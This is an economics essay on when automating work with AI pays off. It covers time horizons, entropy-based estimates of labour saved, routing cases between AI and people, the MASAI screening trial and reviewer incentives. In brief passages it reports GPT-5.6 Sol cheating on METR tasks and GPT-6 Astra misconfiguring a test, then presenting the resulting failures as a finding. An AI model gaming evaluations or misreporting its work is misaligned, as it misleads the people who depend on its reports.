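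The gap can also be expressed as a delay. The 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days, and METR finds a very similar trend at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is 5.6 times the 80% one, or about two and a half doublings. If the trend continues, when the best model can do a task half the time, the best model ten or eleven months later should be able to do it 80% of the time.

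Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending its fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview to 99% implies a horizon of roughly three or four minutes. At the current pace, getting from 50% to 99% on a task of a given length would take almost three years. These figures extrapolate well beyond what the data can support, but they illustrate how much longer a firm might wait for near-perfect work than for a system that is right half the time.

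A firm might try to close the gap sooner by running the agent several times, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a limit to how much this can help. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results, so they could raise the success rate to about two-thirds at most, and only if the firm can tell which attempts succeeded.

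Giving the agent a larger budget for each attempt also has diminishing returns. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord uses a METR chart to compare spending with each agent's time horizon, the length of task it can do half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks (about $10 per task) and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks ($240 per task). The higher rate is the same as Ord's figure for a human engineer. These estimates are probably too high. The budget has to cover the longest tasks an agent completes, so dividing it by the horizon overstates the cost of a typical success, and perhaps the steepness of the curve. Ord also suspects that the prices used for OpenAI's models were too high.

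The horizons are uncertain too. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% reliability and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the strongest models are nearly beyond what the test can measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its 50% horizon ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored the cheating. As of October 2026, METR had no 80% figures for any newer model.

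### What would flatten the curve

When general-purpose models improve, a firm has to pay for less of the accuracy it needs. Suppose radiologists read 95% of scans correctly. To match them, a hospital that starts with a model at 94% has to pay for only one more percentage point, while a developer who starts from guesswork has to pay for every point above chance.

Developers also keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same accuracy. They train small models to imitate large ones, a method known as distillation, and train models to reason more briefly. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million to reach the same score that December. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold.

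Epoch AI gives reasons why this fall in prices may slow down. Models below a certain size may never be good at general work, however well developers train them. Distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so reliable work may not have become as cheap as benchmark prices suggest. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

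Gains in accuracy are likely to stay expensive longest where they depend on people's time. If the remaining mistakes of a system that reads medical scans involve rare diseases, the hospital may need specialists to find and label examples, and cheaper chips do little to reduce their fees. Where the remaining cost is mostly computation, a 13-fold annual fall in price would cut the cost of extra accuracy from $100 per case to less than $1 within two years.

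## How much labour a given accuracy saves

Cheaper accuracy helps a firm only if it saves labour, and a system that reads 90% of scans correctly may save much more or much less than 90% of the reading time. Li and colleagues convert accuracy into time by measuring work as the uncertainty it removes. A worker who classifies an image starts out unsure of the answer and ends up nearly sure. They assume the time this takes is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty.

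### From accuracy to time saved

The uncertainty at the start is the task entropy, −Σ p·ln(p), where *p* is the probability of each possible answer before anyone has looked at the image. With two equally likely answers it is ln 2, or 0.693, and with 500 it is 6.2. The uncertainty that remains after the AI has answered is its cross-entropy loss. The work is finished once the loss falls to the level that matches the required accuracy. The labour substitution ratio is the part of this distance that the AI covers:

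r = (H_task − H_AI)/(H_task − H_required), or 1 if this is greater than 1

Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds and a required accuracy of 95%, and a system's stated confidence always equals its accuracy. If the system is right a fraction *q* of the time, its loss is −q·ln(q) − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q).

| Accuracy of the system | Remaining loss | Share of the work saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.693 | 0 |
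| 60% | 0.673 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.74 |
| 95% (required) | 0.199 | 1 |

The first ten percentage points of accuracy above guessing save 4% of the work, and the last five save 26%. Each additional point therefore saves more work than the one before, but also costs more, and partial automation is cheapest only if the cost per point rises faster than the saving per point. The savings also depend on the accuracy the hospital requires. If it required 99%, the 95% system would save 78% of the work and the 90% system 58%.

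These figures are only illustrative. Li and colleagues estimate the loss at each accuracy from the same image-recognition experiment they used to fit their scaling law. With their rounded coefficients, a 90% system saves 85% to 89% of the work in this example, and an 80% system saves 58% to 69%. The lower figures use 0.693 as the task entropy, and the higher ones use the fitted loss of a system that guesses. One likely reason for the gap at 80% is that real classifiers are more confident on some images than on others, which lowers the average loss.

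As the number of possible answers grows, the share of work saved first rises and then falls. The small configuration from the last section saves 80% of the work with two possible answers, 87% with five and 70% with a hundred. More answers make the problem harder for the AI, but they also give a person more to do, so there is more time to save. Up to about ten answers, the two effects roughly cancel. With 1,000 answers, which is beyond the range of the experiment, the same system would save only 8%.

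### Where the inputs come from

To apply the ratio to real jobs, Li and colleagues needed to know the accuracy required for each of 420 visual tasks in the O\*NET catalogue. In July and November 2023, they surveyed 3,778 US adults through Prolific, an online panel. All had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. Respondents estimated how often workers get the task wrong, and how often someone who had to guess would, "e.g. while blindfolded". The researchers threw out illogical answers, such as those in which workers erred more often than guessers, and averaged the rest.

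Each task has at least five responses and about ten on average, which is few given how much the labour saving depends on the error rate. If four people put the error rate at 5% and a fifth puts it at 25%, the average is 9%. The 90%-accurate system in the table would then save 94% of the work, up from 74% at an error rate of 5%.

Accuracy is also a poor standard for rare findings. If only 5% of scans show a tumour, someone who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. The task entropy is then 0.199, the same as the required loss. By this measure the radiologist has no work to do, even though the hospital employs radiologists largely to find that 5%.

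To measure each task's complexity, the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to estimate how many separate visual decisions the task involves, how many possible answers each decision has, and what share of the task is visual. Five researchers then reviewed the estimates. The instructions to the model included worked examples. In one, a light-truck driver inspecting a vehicle makes between 6 and 20 yes-or-no checks. In another, a zoologist identifying an animal makes one decision among 20 to 500 species. Because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, going from 20 species to 500 only roughly doubles the human work, from 3.0 to 6.2.

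The visual share of a task is based on importance rather than time. GPT-4o scored the task's visual and other activities from 1 to 10 for importance, and the visual activities' share of the total points became the share of the task that AI could take over. In the truck example, looking at the parts scores 8, while listening to the engine and feeling the tyres score 1 each, so the visual share is 80%. A driver might well spend more than 10% of the time listening to the engine.

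### From reaction times to working hours

The assumption that time is proportional to uncertainty comes from experimental psychology. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, traces the first data to experiments that Merkel ran in 1885. His subjects rested ten fingers on ten keys and raised the one that matched the numeral they saw. In 1952 William Hick showed that response times in such experiments rise with the logarithm of the number of choices. Ray Hyman extended the result in 1953 to choices that are not equally likely. The Hick–Hyman law is usually written

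T = a + b·H

where *H* is the entropy in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or 0.693 in the units used above).

The time needed to choose rises linearly with uncertainty, but not in proportion to it, because of the constant *a*. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* cites typical values from nine studies of young people of 270 milliseconds for the constant and 27 milliseconds for each bit. Choosing among eight options (three bits) therefore takes 351 milliseconds, and choosing between two (one bit) takes 297. A hint that cut eight options to two would remove two-thirds of the uncertainty but only 15% of the time.

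The constant covers steps such as seeing the signal and moving the finger, and office work has similar fixed steps. Suppose that half of an eight-minute reading is spent opening and looking through the images, whatever the software has found. The 90% system in the table would then save 74% of the other four minutes, or 37% of the whole. Raising its accuracy to 95% would save the remaining 63%, because nobody would need to open the scan. A fixed amount of time per case therefore makes partial automation less attractive and full automation more so.

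Proportionality may be a reasonable assumption for a long task made up of many small decisions, each with its own constant. If the AI removes whole decisions, it also removes their constants, so the time saved is again roughly proportional to the uncertainty removed. Li and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they describe entropy as a count of equivalent decisions. The argument applies better to a driver's checklist than to a single difficult judgement about a shadow on a lung.

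Practice may weaken the law, which matters here because most workers whom a firm might replace have had a great deal of practice. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, some researchers found that the law holds only for unpractised subjects, and that the number of choices makes no difference in well-trained ones. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* calls the evidence inconclusive, since two studies still found sizeable effects after 5,000 and 15,000 trials.

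The labour saved also depends on the type of decision. Li and colleagues cite *Human Decision Time in Uncertain Binary Choice* (2022) in support of their assumption, but its results are mixed. Three postgraduates took part in two experiments of 300 trials each. In the first, they clicked on a circle of a named colour among up to eight circles, and their times rose in a straight line with entropy, as the Hick–Hyman law predicts. In the second, they saw some of 25 coloured squares, guessed which of two colours was more common overall, and then stated how sure they were. The fitted time rose exponentially, from 1.3 seconds when they were certain to about 3.5 when they thought the odds were even. The paper concludes that the law suits choices governed by a known rule but not those that depend on judgement. Diagnosis often depends on judgement. On an exponential curve, a moderately accurate system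 would save more of the thinking time than the ratio implies, so the error from assuming a straight line runs in the opposite direction from the one caused by the constant.

Studies of reading provide evidence from a task closer to ordinary work. They use surprisal, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability of a word given the words before it, which is the same formula as a model's loss on a single image. Lowder, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Lexical Predictability during Natural Reading*, found that people spend longer on words with higher surprisal and on words that remove more uncertainty about what follows. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* describes the relation between surprisal and reading time as roughly linear across many datasets. Entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next word, predicts reading time less reliably. In *Executive resources shape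 the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, people with nothing else to attend to read faster when the next word was more uncertain.

Other researchers doubt that ordinary entropy is the right measure. *A Context-Sensitive Alternative to Hick’s Law of Choice Reaction Times* (2023) argues that entropy predicts decision times poorly when the alternatives have a structure, as diagnoses do. In *Decision Times in the Luce Model*, Funaki, Ma and Rommeswinkel (2025) use a different family of measures, Tsallis entropy, and test it on more than 37,000 decisions about lotteries for household items. The choice of formula may not matter much here, because with one common member of that family, 1 − Σ p², the 90% system in the table would save 79% of the work and the 80% system 44%, close to the original 74% and 39%.

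All these experiments time single choices or single words, which take seconds at most. They make it plausible that people work faster when less is uncertain, but they cannot show that removing 74% of the uncertainty from a radiologist's day removes 74% of the working hours. Li and colleagues offer no measurements of working time that would show this either.

### Taking over from the AI

The ratio also holds only if a worker can start where the AI stopped. Li and colleagues treat AI and people as perfect substitutes, which they call a benchmark case and justify on the grounds that the output of a single task is hard to measure. The assumption is believable in one of their examples, where software narrows a long list of possible findings to a short one and the radiologist chooses from it.

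A bare yes or no gives the radiologist no such head start. If software is right on 80% of scans and equally confident in every answer, any scan could be one of its mistakes. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time and re-reads a random half of the scans would bring overall accuracy to 87.5%. To reach 95%, the radiologist has to re-read every scan. The ratio implies a saving of 39%, but the hospital saves nothing unless a first opinion makes each reading faster.

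Other software with the same 80% accuracy might be certain, and right, about 60 scans in every 100, and no better than a coin toss on the other 40. Its average loss is only 0.277, and the ratio rises to 84%. The hospital can save time by sending radiologists only scans from the uncertain group, but they would still have to read a third of all scans to bring the accuracy to 95%, so the saving is 67%. If they read only 16% of scans, in line with the 84% ratio, the average loss would fall to the required level, but only 87% of the answers would be right. Certainty about the easy scans lowers the average loss without correcting any mistakes on the hard ones.

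Overconfidence has the opposite effect on the ratio. Software that is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93, which is worse than a coin toss. Three systems with identical accuracy can therefore have very different ratios, depending on how well their stated confidence separates the scans they get right from the ones they get wrong. Li and colleagues use one fitted curve from accuracy to loss, which in effect assumes that every system's stated confidence is about as reliable as that of the image classifiers in their experiment.

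### Other ways to convert accuracy into time

Li and colleagues leave language-based systems to future work. They expect the same logic to apply, but their measure may not carry over easily. A language model's loss depends on how well it predicts the next word, and much of the uncertainty about the next word concerns wording. A radiologist can phrase the same report in many equally good ways, so a model could predict the exact words better without saving much editing. There is also no fixed list of possible reports from which to calculate the task entropy.

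For this kind of work, it may be better to start from time, as Eloundou and colleagues did in their exposure ratings. A firm could use METR's time horizons to estimate how many hours of its work an agent would complete, provided that its tasks resemble METR's and it can recognise the failures without much work.

An even simpler approach is to have a worker check every answer and redo the wrong ones. If checking takes a share *v* of the time needed to do the task by hand, and catches every error, then a system of accuracy *q* saves

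q − v

With *v* at one quarter, an 80% system saves 55% of the time, a 90% system 65% and a 95% system 70%. Each extra point of accuracy saves the same amount of time, whereas under the entropy measure the last few points save the most. However accurate the system becomes, the worker still spends a quarter of the time checking until the firm trusts it enough to stop the checks.

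## Dividing cases between AI and people, and checking the output

A firm can let an AI system decide the cases it is most likely to get right and give people the rest, or it can have a person review everything the system produces. Dividing the cases saves labour only if the firm can tell in advance which answers are reliable, and reviewing everything does so only if checking an answer is much quicker than producing one.

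### A threshold for handing over cases

C. K. Chow worked out the rule for dividing cases in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. A machine that reads printed characters can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow assigned a cost to each error and a smaller cost to each rejection. The machine should answer whenever its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of a rejection.

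People make mistakes too, so a hospital needs one more term. Let *p* be the probability that the software is right about a scan, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, *c* the cost of a radiologist's time and *e* the radiologist's error rate. Leaving the scan to the software costs (1 − p)·L on average. Giving it to a radiologist costs c + e·L. The software should therefore decide when

p ≥ 1 − e − c/L

An eight-minute reading by a radiologist at $150 an hour costs $20. Suppose a wrong answer costs $400 and radiologists are right 95% of the time. Subtracting their 5% error rate and the ratio of the two costs ($20/$400) gives a threshold of 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 90%. The table applies this threshold to 100 scans and leaves out the price of the software.

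| Software's chance of being right | Scans | Cost per scan if the software decides | Cost per scan if a radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | $4 | $40 |
| 93% | 30 | $28 | $40 |
| 80% | 20 | $80 | $40 |
| 60% | 10 | $160 | $40 |

The software should read the first 70 scans. The total cost is then $2,200, compared with $4,000 if radiologists read every scan and $4,200 if the software does. Software that is less accurate overall than the radiologists, at 89.5%, can still cut the hospital's costs almost in half. Dividing the scans this way is also more accurate, at 96%, than using either the software or the radiologists alone.

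This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the software's stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 93% of the scans where it reports 93%. A hospital with enough past cases can check this and correct the numbers. The second is that radiologists are right on 95% of the scans in every group. Scans that are hard for the software may also be hard for radiologists, which is harder to detect from the software's output. If radiologists get only 85% of the difficult scans right, a reading costs $80 once their errors are included, and the hospital gains nothing by taking the third group away from the software.

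Dividing the scans between software and radiologists can even be less accurate than having either one read them all. Suppose that on half of the scans the software is right 95% of the time and radiologists are always right, while on the other half the software is right 60% of the time and radiologists 50%. The software alone gets 77.5% right and the radiologists alone get 75%. If the software reads the half on which it is more confident and the radiologists read the rest, the combined accuracy is only 72.5%.

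*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this. Without further assumptions, a fixed rule for combining two sets of calibrated predictions must in effect always follow the same one to guarantee that it never does worse than the weaker of the two. The paper suggests a safer arrangement in which one party picks out only the "obvious" cases, and it warns that high confidence alone does not make a case obvious. The theorem covers every possible situation, including perverse ones like my example, so it does not show that dividing cases usually fails. But it means a hospital should measure how well its radiologists do on the scans it plans to send them, because their accuracy on those scans may differ from their average.

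### Measuring how people respond to the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to take this measurement for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability *x* that it is. If the AI decides, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If a person sees *x* and then decides, the chance of a right answer is V(*x*), which the firm can estimate from past decisions. The AI should decide the cases where its chance of being right is higher than V(*x*), and people should decide the rest.

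They call V a sufficient statistic because the firm needs to know nothing else about its workers to find the most accurate arrangement. V already includes the effects of people ignoring the AI, relying on it too much, or no longer trying when its confidence is high. The shape of V also determines how much the firm should tell people. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40% and another at 60%. The firm could show people both numbers or report 50% for each. If V is convex (curved like a bowl), people are right more often on average when they see the exact numbers.

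The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, however the AI arrived at it. To test this, the researchers ran an online experiment in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. The researchers estimated V from the results and used it to predict how well other arrangements would work. In September, they tested five arrangements on new participants, who each judged 40 statements. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the outcome.

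The table gives the main results from the second stage. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero for those the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
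| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people was more accurate than having people decide with the AI's help, and took less than half the time. Once the statements were divided, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference, and the gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. People only received statements that the AI rated between about one-third and two-thirds likely to be true, and a probability of 45% or 55% gives a person very little information. The AI's useful probabilities were for the statements it was confident about, which people no longer received.

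Agarwal and colleagues looked for the most accurate arrangement and treated people's time as free. For a firm that pays wages, the simpler division looks even better. It produced 1.4 more correct answers per hundred statements than leaving everything to the AI, and took about 27 minutes of work, or 19 minutes per extra correct answer. Showing people the probabilities as well took a further 33 minutes per extra correct answer, if it helped at all. People spent most of that time on statements that the simpler division would have left to the AI.

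People who saw the AI's probability did worse than the AI because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements that participants in the first stage rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. If people had combined the AI's probability correctly with what they knew, they would have been right at least as often as the AI, and automation could have saved time but not raised accuracy.

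The same function can also predict the effect of using a better AI. An August 2026 version of the paper replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best share of statements for people to decide fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People would now have to judge about 35 statements for each extra correct answer, compared with 20 before. Partial automation is still the most accurate choice, but a firm would need to value each correct answer quite highly to pay for it. The true gain could be larger or smaller, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes by Sol that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

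### Radiologists and mammograms

The method grew out of an earlier experiment with radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had radiologists assess the same cases with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses, and on some cases the radiologists did better without them. The paper concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions better, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

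The radiologists' main mistake was giving the AI too little weight. The right weight for independent evidence is 1, but they gave their own judgement 0.87 and the AI's prediction 0.26. At 0.26, a radiologist with no opinion either way would treat a 90% prediction from the AI as 64%. The online fact-checkers instead gave their own judgement too much weight, at 1.6, and gave the AI 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is only a guess, because it rests on one experiment with professionals and one with amateurs.

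Weights near 1 can also be wrong. A radiologist and an AI system that look at the same scan share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. AI advice can improve or worsen these people's decisions, and in some cases the firm does better using the AI alone. The outcome depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's and how good the AI is.

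The best evidence from actual practice comes from MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

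This is a cautious form of threshold routing, since the AI never cleared a woman by itself and determined only whether a second person should read her mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload still fell by 44%. If every mammogram in the standard group had exactly two readings, that would leave about 1.12 readings per mammogram with AI, so roughly one in eight got a second reader. The ASCO Post reports that screening with AI also found 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives.

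The final results, published in January 2026, concern the cancers that screening missed. Doctors diagnose these interval cancers between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

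Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer turned up later as interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers had not changed, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell the two groups apart, although the AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types.

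The result is encouraging for a hospital's costs however the remaining doubt is resolved, because the AI group needed a little over half the reading time and did no worse on any main measure. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images, because every woman in the AI group got both. It also did not test letting the AI clear the lowest-risk scans alone, which would save more labour.

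### Reviewing and redoing the work

Much office work has no simple yes or no for an AI system to be confident about. A firm that uses AI to draft a contract or a market analysis usually has someone read the draft. If prompting and review take a share *v* of the time needed to do the task by hand, and the draft is acceptable with probability *w*, then a worker who redoes every unacceptable draft spends

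v + (1 − w)

of the original time. This beats unaided work whenever *w* is greater than *v*. It is the simple saving from the last section, which, unlike the entropy-based ratio, starts from working time.

The worker can also ask the AI to try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, then after *n* failed attempts the worker gives up and does the task by hand, and the expected time, as a share of the time by hand, is

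v·(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ

As *n* grows, this approaches *v*/*w*. Trying again is worthwhile if *w* is greater than *v*, the same condition as for trying once, because the worker faces the same choice after a failure as before.

OpenAI used this kind of arithmetic in GDPval (2025), a test of AI on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI, reports that GPT-5 had a win rate of 38.8% against human experts, and that using it in a collaborative workflow made the work 39% faster and improved its cost by 63%. If "39% faster" means 1.39 times the speed, the work took 28% less time. Assuming unlimited retries, this implies that prompting and review took about 28% as long per attempt as doing the task by hand. If people instead tried the AI only once before redoing the work themselves, they would save about 11% of their time.

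So a model that fails on six tasks in ten can still save time, provided review is quick. But most of the saving in this example comes from retrying, which works much less well in practice than in the formula. In METR's results for GPT-5, an agent that failed a task once often failed it every time. The worker also has to recognise an acceptable draft. According to the podcast, human graders in GDPval agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so one reviewer may accept a draft that another would send back.

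Newer models succeed more often, but they can still fall short on demanding work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of six models on tasks from its own work, such as research and graphic design. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

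When an AI scores 82% on a task, a person may still have more than 18% of the work left to do. When no draft is acceptable as it stands, *w* is zero, and the firm gains only if reviewing and repairing a draft takes less time than starting again. If review takes a quarter of the time the task would take without AI, and repairs take another 18%, the worker saves 57%. If the faults lie in the hardest part of the task and repairs take 60%, the worker saves 15%. If repairs take 80%, using the AI takes longer than working without it.

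*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons to expect that the faults do lie in the harder parts. In an October round of the same test, models tended to do well on clearly defined tasks like coding and worse on anything that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the write-up would probably have missed the error. Catching it required checking the set-up, which takes much longer than reading a page of conclusions.

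The firm cannot easily hand the review to the AI either, because in the November test models preferred their own output to better work by people. However, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Charts are also quick to check. Review and repair therefore seem best suited to work where mistakes are visible on the page. One check can sometimes cover several consecutive AI steps, which lowers the cost of review per step.

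### Attention when mistakes are rare

So far we have assumed that *v* is fixed and that the reviewer catches every mistake. In practice, people look less carefully when they expect the AI to be right. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds.

An earlier field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), found that a better AI system can make people careless enough to cancel its benefit. Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI help of differing quality for judging job applications. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise AI assessments cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with the less precise AI.

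The AI systems of 2022 made many more mistakes than current ones, so the experiment now matters mainly for the mechanism it revealed. Later results suggest that the strength of this mechanism varies a good deal. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probabilities reduced the time they spent by only 8% overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort made people's own judgement 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated very likely false, but only 0.1 points less accurate on average. Cutting effort is also partly sensible, because if an AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer gains little by spending as long on each answer as before.

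What suits the reviewer may not suit the firm, which bears the cost of a missed error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) argue that careful oversight becomes more expensive to secure as failures become rarer. A simple bonus scheme shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking properly for a month costs a reviewer effort worth $1,000, and that the firm cannot observe the effort. It sees only whether a failure has slipped through. It pays a bonus in every month without one. A careful reviewer always earns the bonus, but a careless one also earns it in any month when the AI happens to make no serious error. If the chance of such an error in a month is *f*, careful work is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least

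$1,000/f

When serious errors occur in half of all months, a $2,000 bonus is enough to motivate $1,000 of review effort. For the same effort, the firm needs a $10,000 bonus if errors occur in one month in ten, and $100,000 if they occur in one month in a hundred. Long before errors become that rare, the firm would do better either to accept them or not to use the AI for this work. Improving the AI can therefore push the firm towards a corner solution, with no human review, while the remaining errors are still costly.

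The firm can reduce this expense by recording how long reviewers spend on each case, or by planting known errors among the real cases, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a careless reviewer is almost certain to miss at least one planted error a month, the bonus falls back to little more than $1,000. But planted errors take time to prepare and review, and they test only for the kinds of mistake someone at the firm has thought of.

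Threshold routing avoids some of the problem by changing which cases people see. A radiologist who reads a thousand mammograms finds cancer in only a few. In the Swedish trial, the AI sent its highest-risk group to two readers, so the second reader saw cancer more often than someone who reads every mammogram. This may help keep people alert, though the trial did not measure alertness.

### Are pairs better than the better partner?

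The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also tended to produce gains when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and losses when the AI was better.

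The fact-checking results fit this pattern. When people made every decision but could see GPT-4o's probabilities, they were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for people alone and 73.3% for the AI alone. The predicted gap is wider with GPT-5.6 Sol, with 83.0% accuracy for people who see its probabilities and 86.4% for the AI alone. If that prediction is right, the meta-analysis's average result will become more common in decision tasks as AI improves, because the AI will more often outperform people.

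In the fact-checking experiment, however, dividing the cases did better than either people or AI alone. The meta-analysis average is weak evidence about this approach, because most of its experiments gave people an AI's output and let them decide. The fact-checking experiment was a single study of amateurs, and the gain over AI alone was 1.6 points, but its second stage could have shown the predictions to be wrong. MASAI was much larger and took place in real clinics. It showed that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists without it, but it did not test whether dividing the cases beats AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI.

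The meta-analysis compares each pair with the better of the two partners working alone. That is a sensible standard for accuracy, but a firm also pays for time, so a pair that is slightly less accurate than an expert alone may still be the cheapest choice if it does the work in half the time. If the AI alone is more accurate than the pair, however, a human reviewer added for safety can reduce both accuracy and savings. I think this second case matters more in deciding how much to automate.

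### When failures are severe

So far, each error in the hospital example has cost $400. The table shows what happens to the same 100 scans when that cost changes.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Scans left to the software | Total cost when divided | Total cost if radiologists read all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 75% | 90 | $900 | $2,500 |
| $400 | 90% | 70 | $2,200 | $4,000 |
| $4,000 | 94.5% | 40 | $14,800 | $22,000 |

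The software is equally accurate in every row, but the best degree of automation falls from 90% to 40% as errors become more costly. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) derives the same relationship in a more general form. The expected loss from a decision is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that the failure causes harm, times the severity of that harm. More automation raises the second probability because fewer people are there to stop a failure. The best degree of automation is the point where the operating costs saved by a little more automation equal the extra expected harm.

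Suppose full automation would save $10 per decision, and partial automation saves a proportional amount. The system fails on 1% of decisions, and at a degree of automation *A* a failure causes harm with probability *A*². If the harm costs *S* dollars, the firm gains 10A − 0.01·S·A², which is highest at

A* = 500/S, or 1 if this is greater than 1

With harm of $500 or less, the firm should automate fully. The best degree of automation is a half at $1,000 and a quarter at $2,000. Srivastava and Sah show that it also falls if the system fails more often or if human oversight gets cheaper.

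The paper's main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. The paper estimates that stronger human controls would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to about $45 million. These estimates deserve little weight because the paper assumes most of the inputs and infers the remaining one, a 98% chance of failure, from the size of a single loss, which can't establish a probability. The example is more useful as a reminder that a firm can respond to severe risks by testing more or making the system easier to stop, and doesn't always have to automate less.

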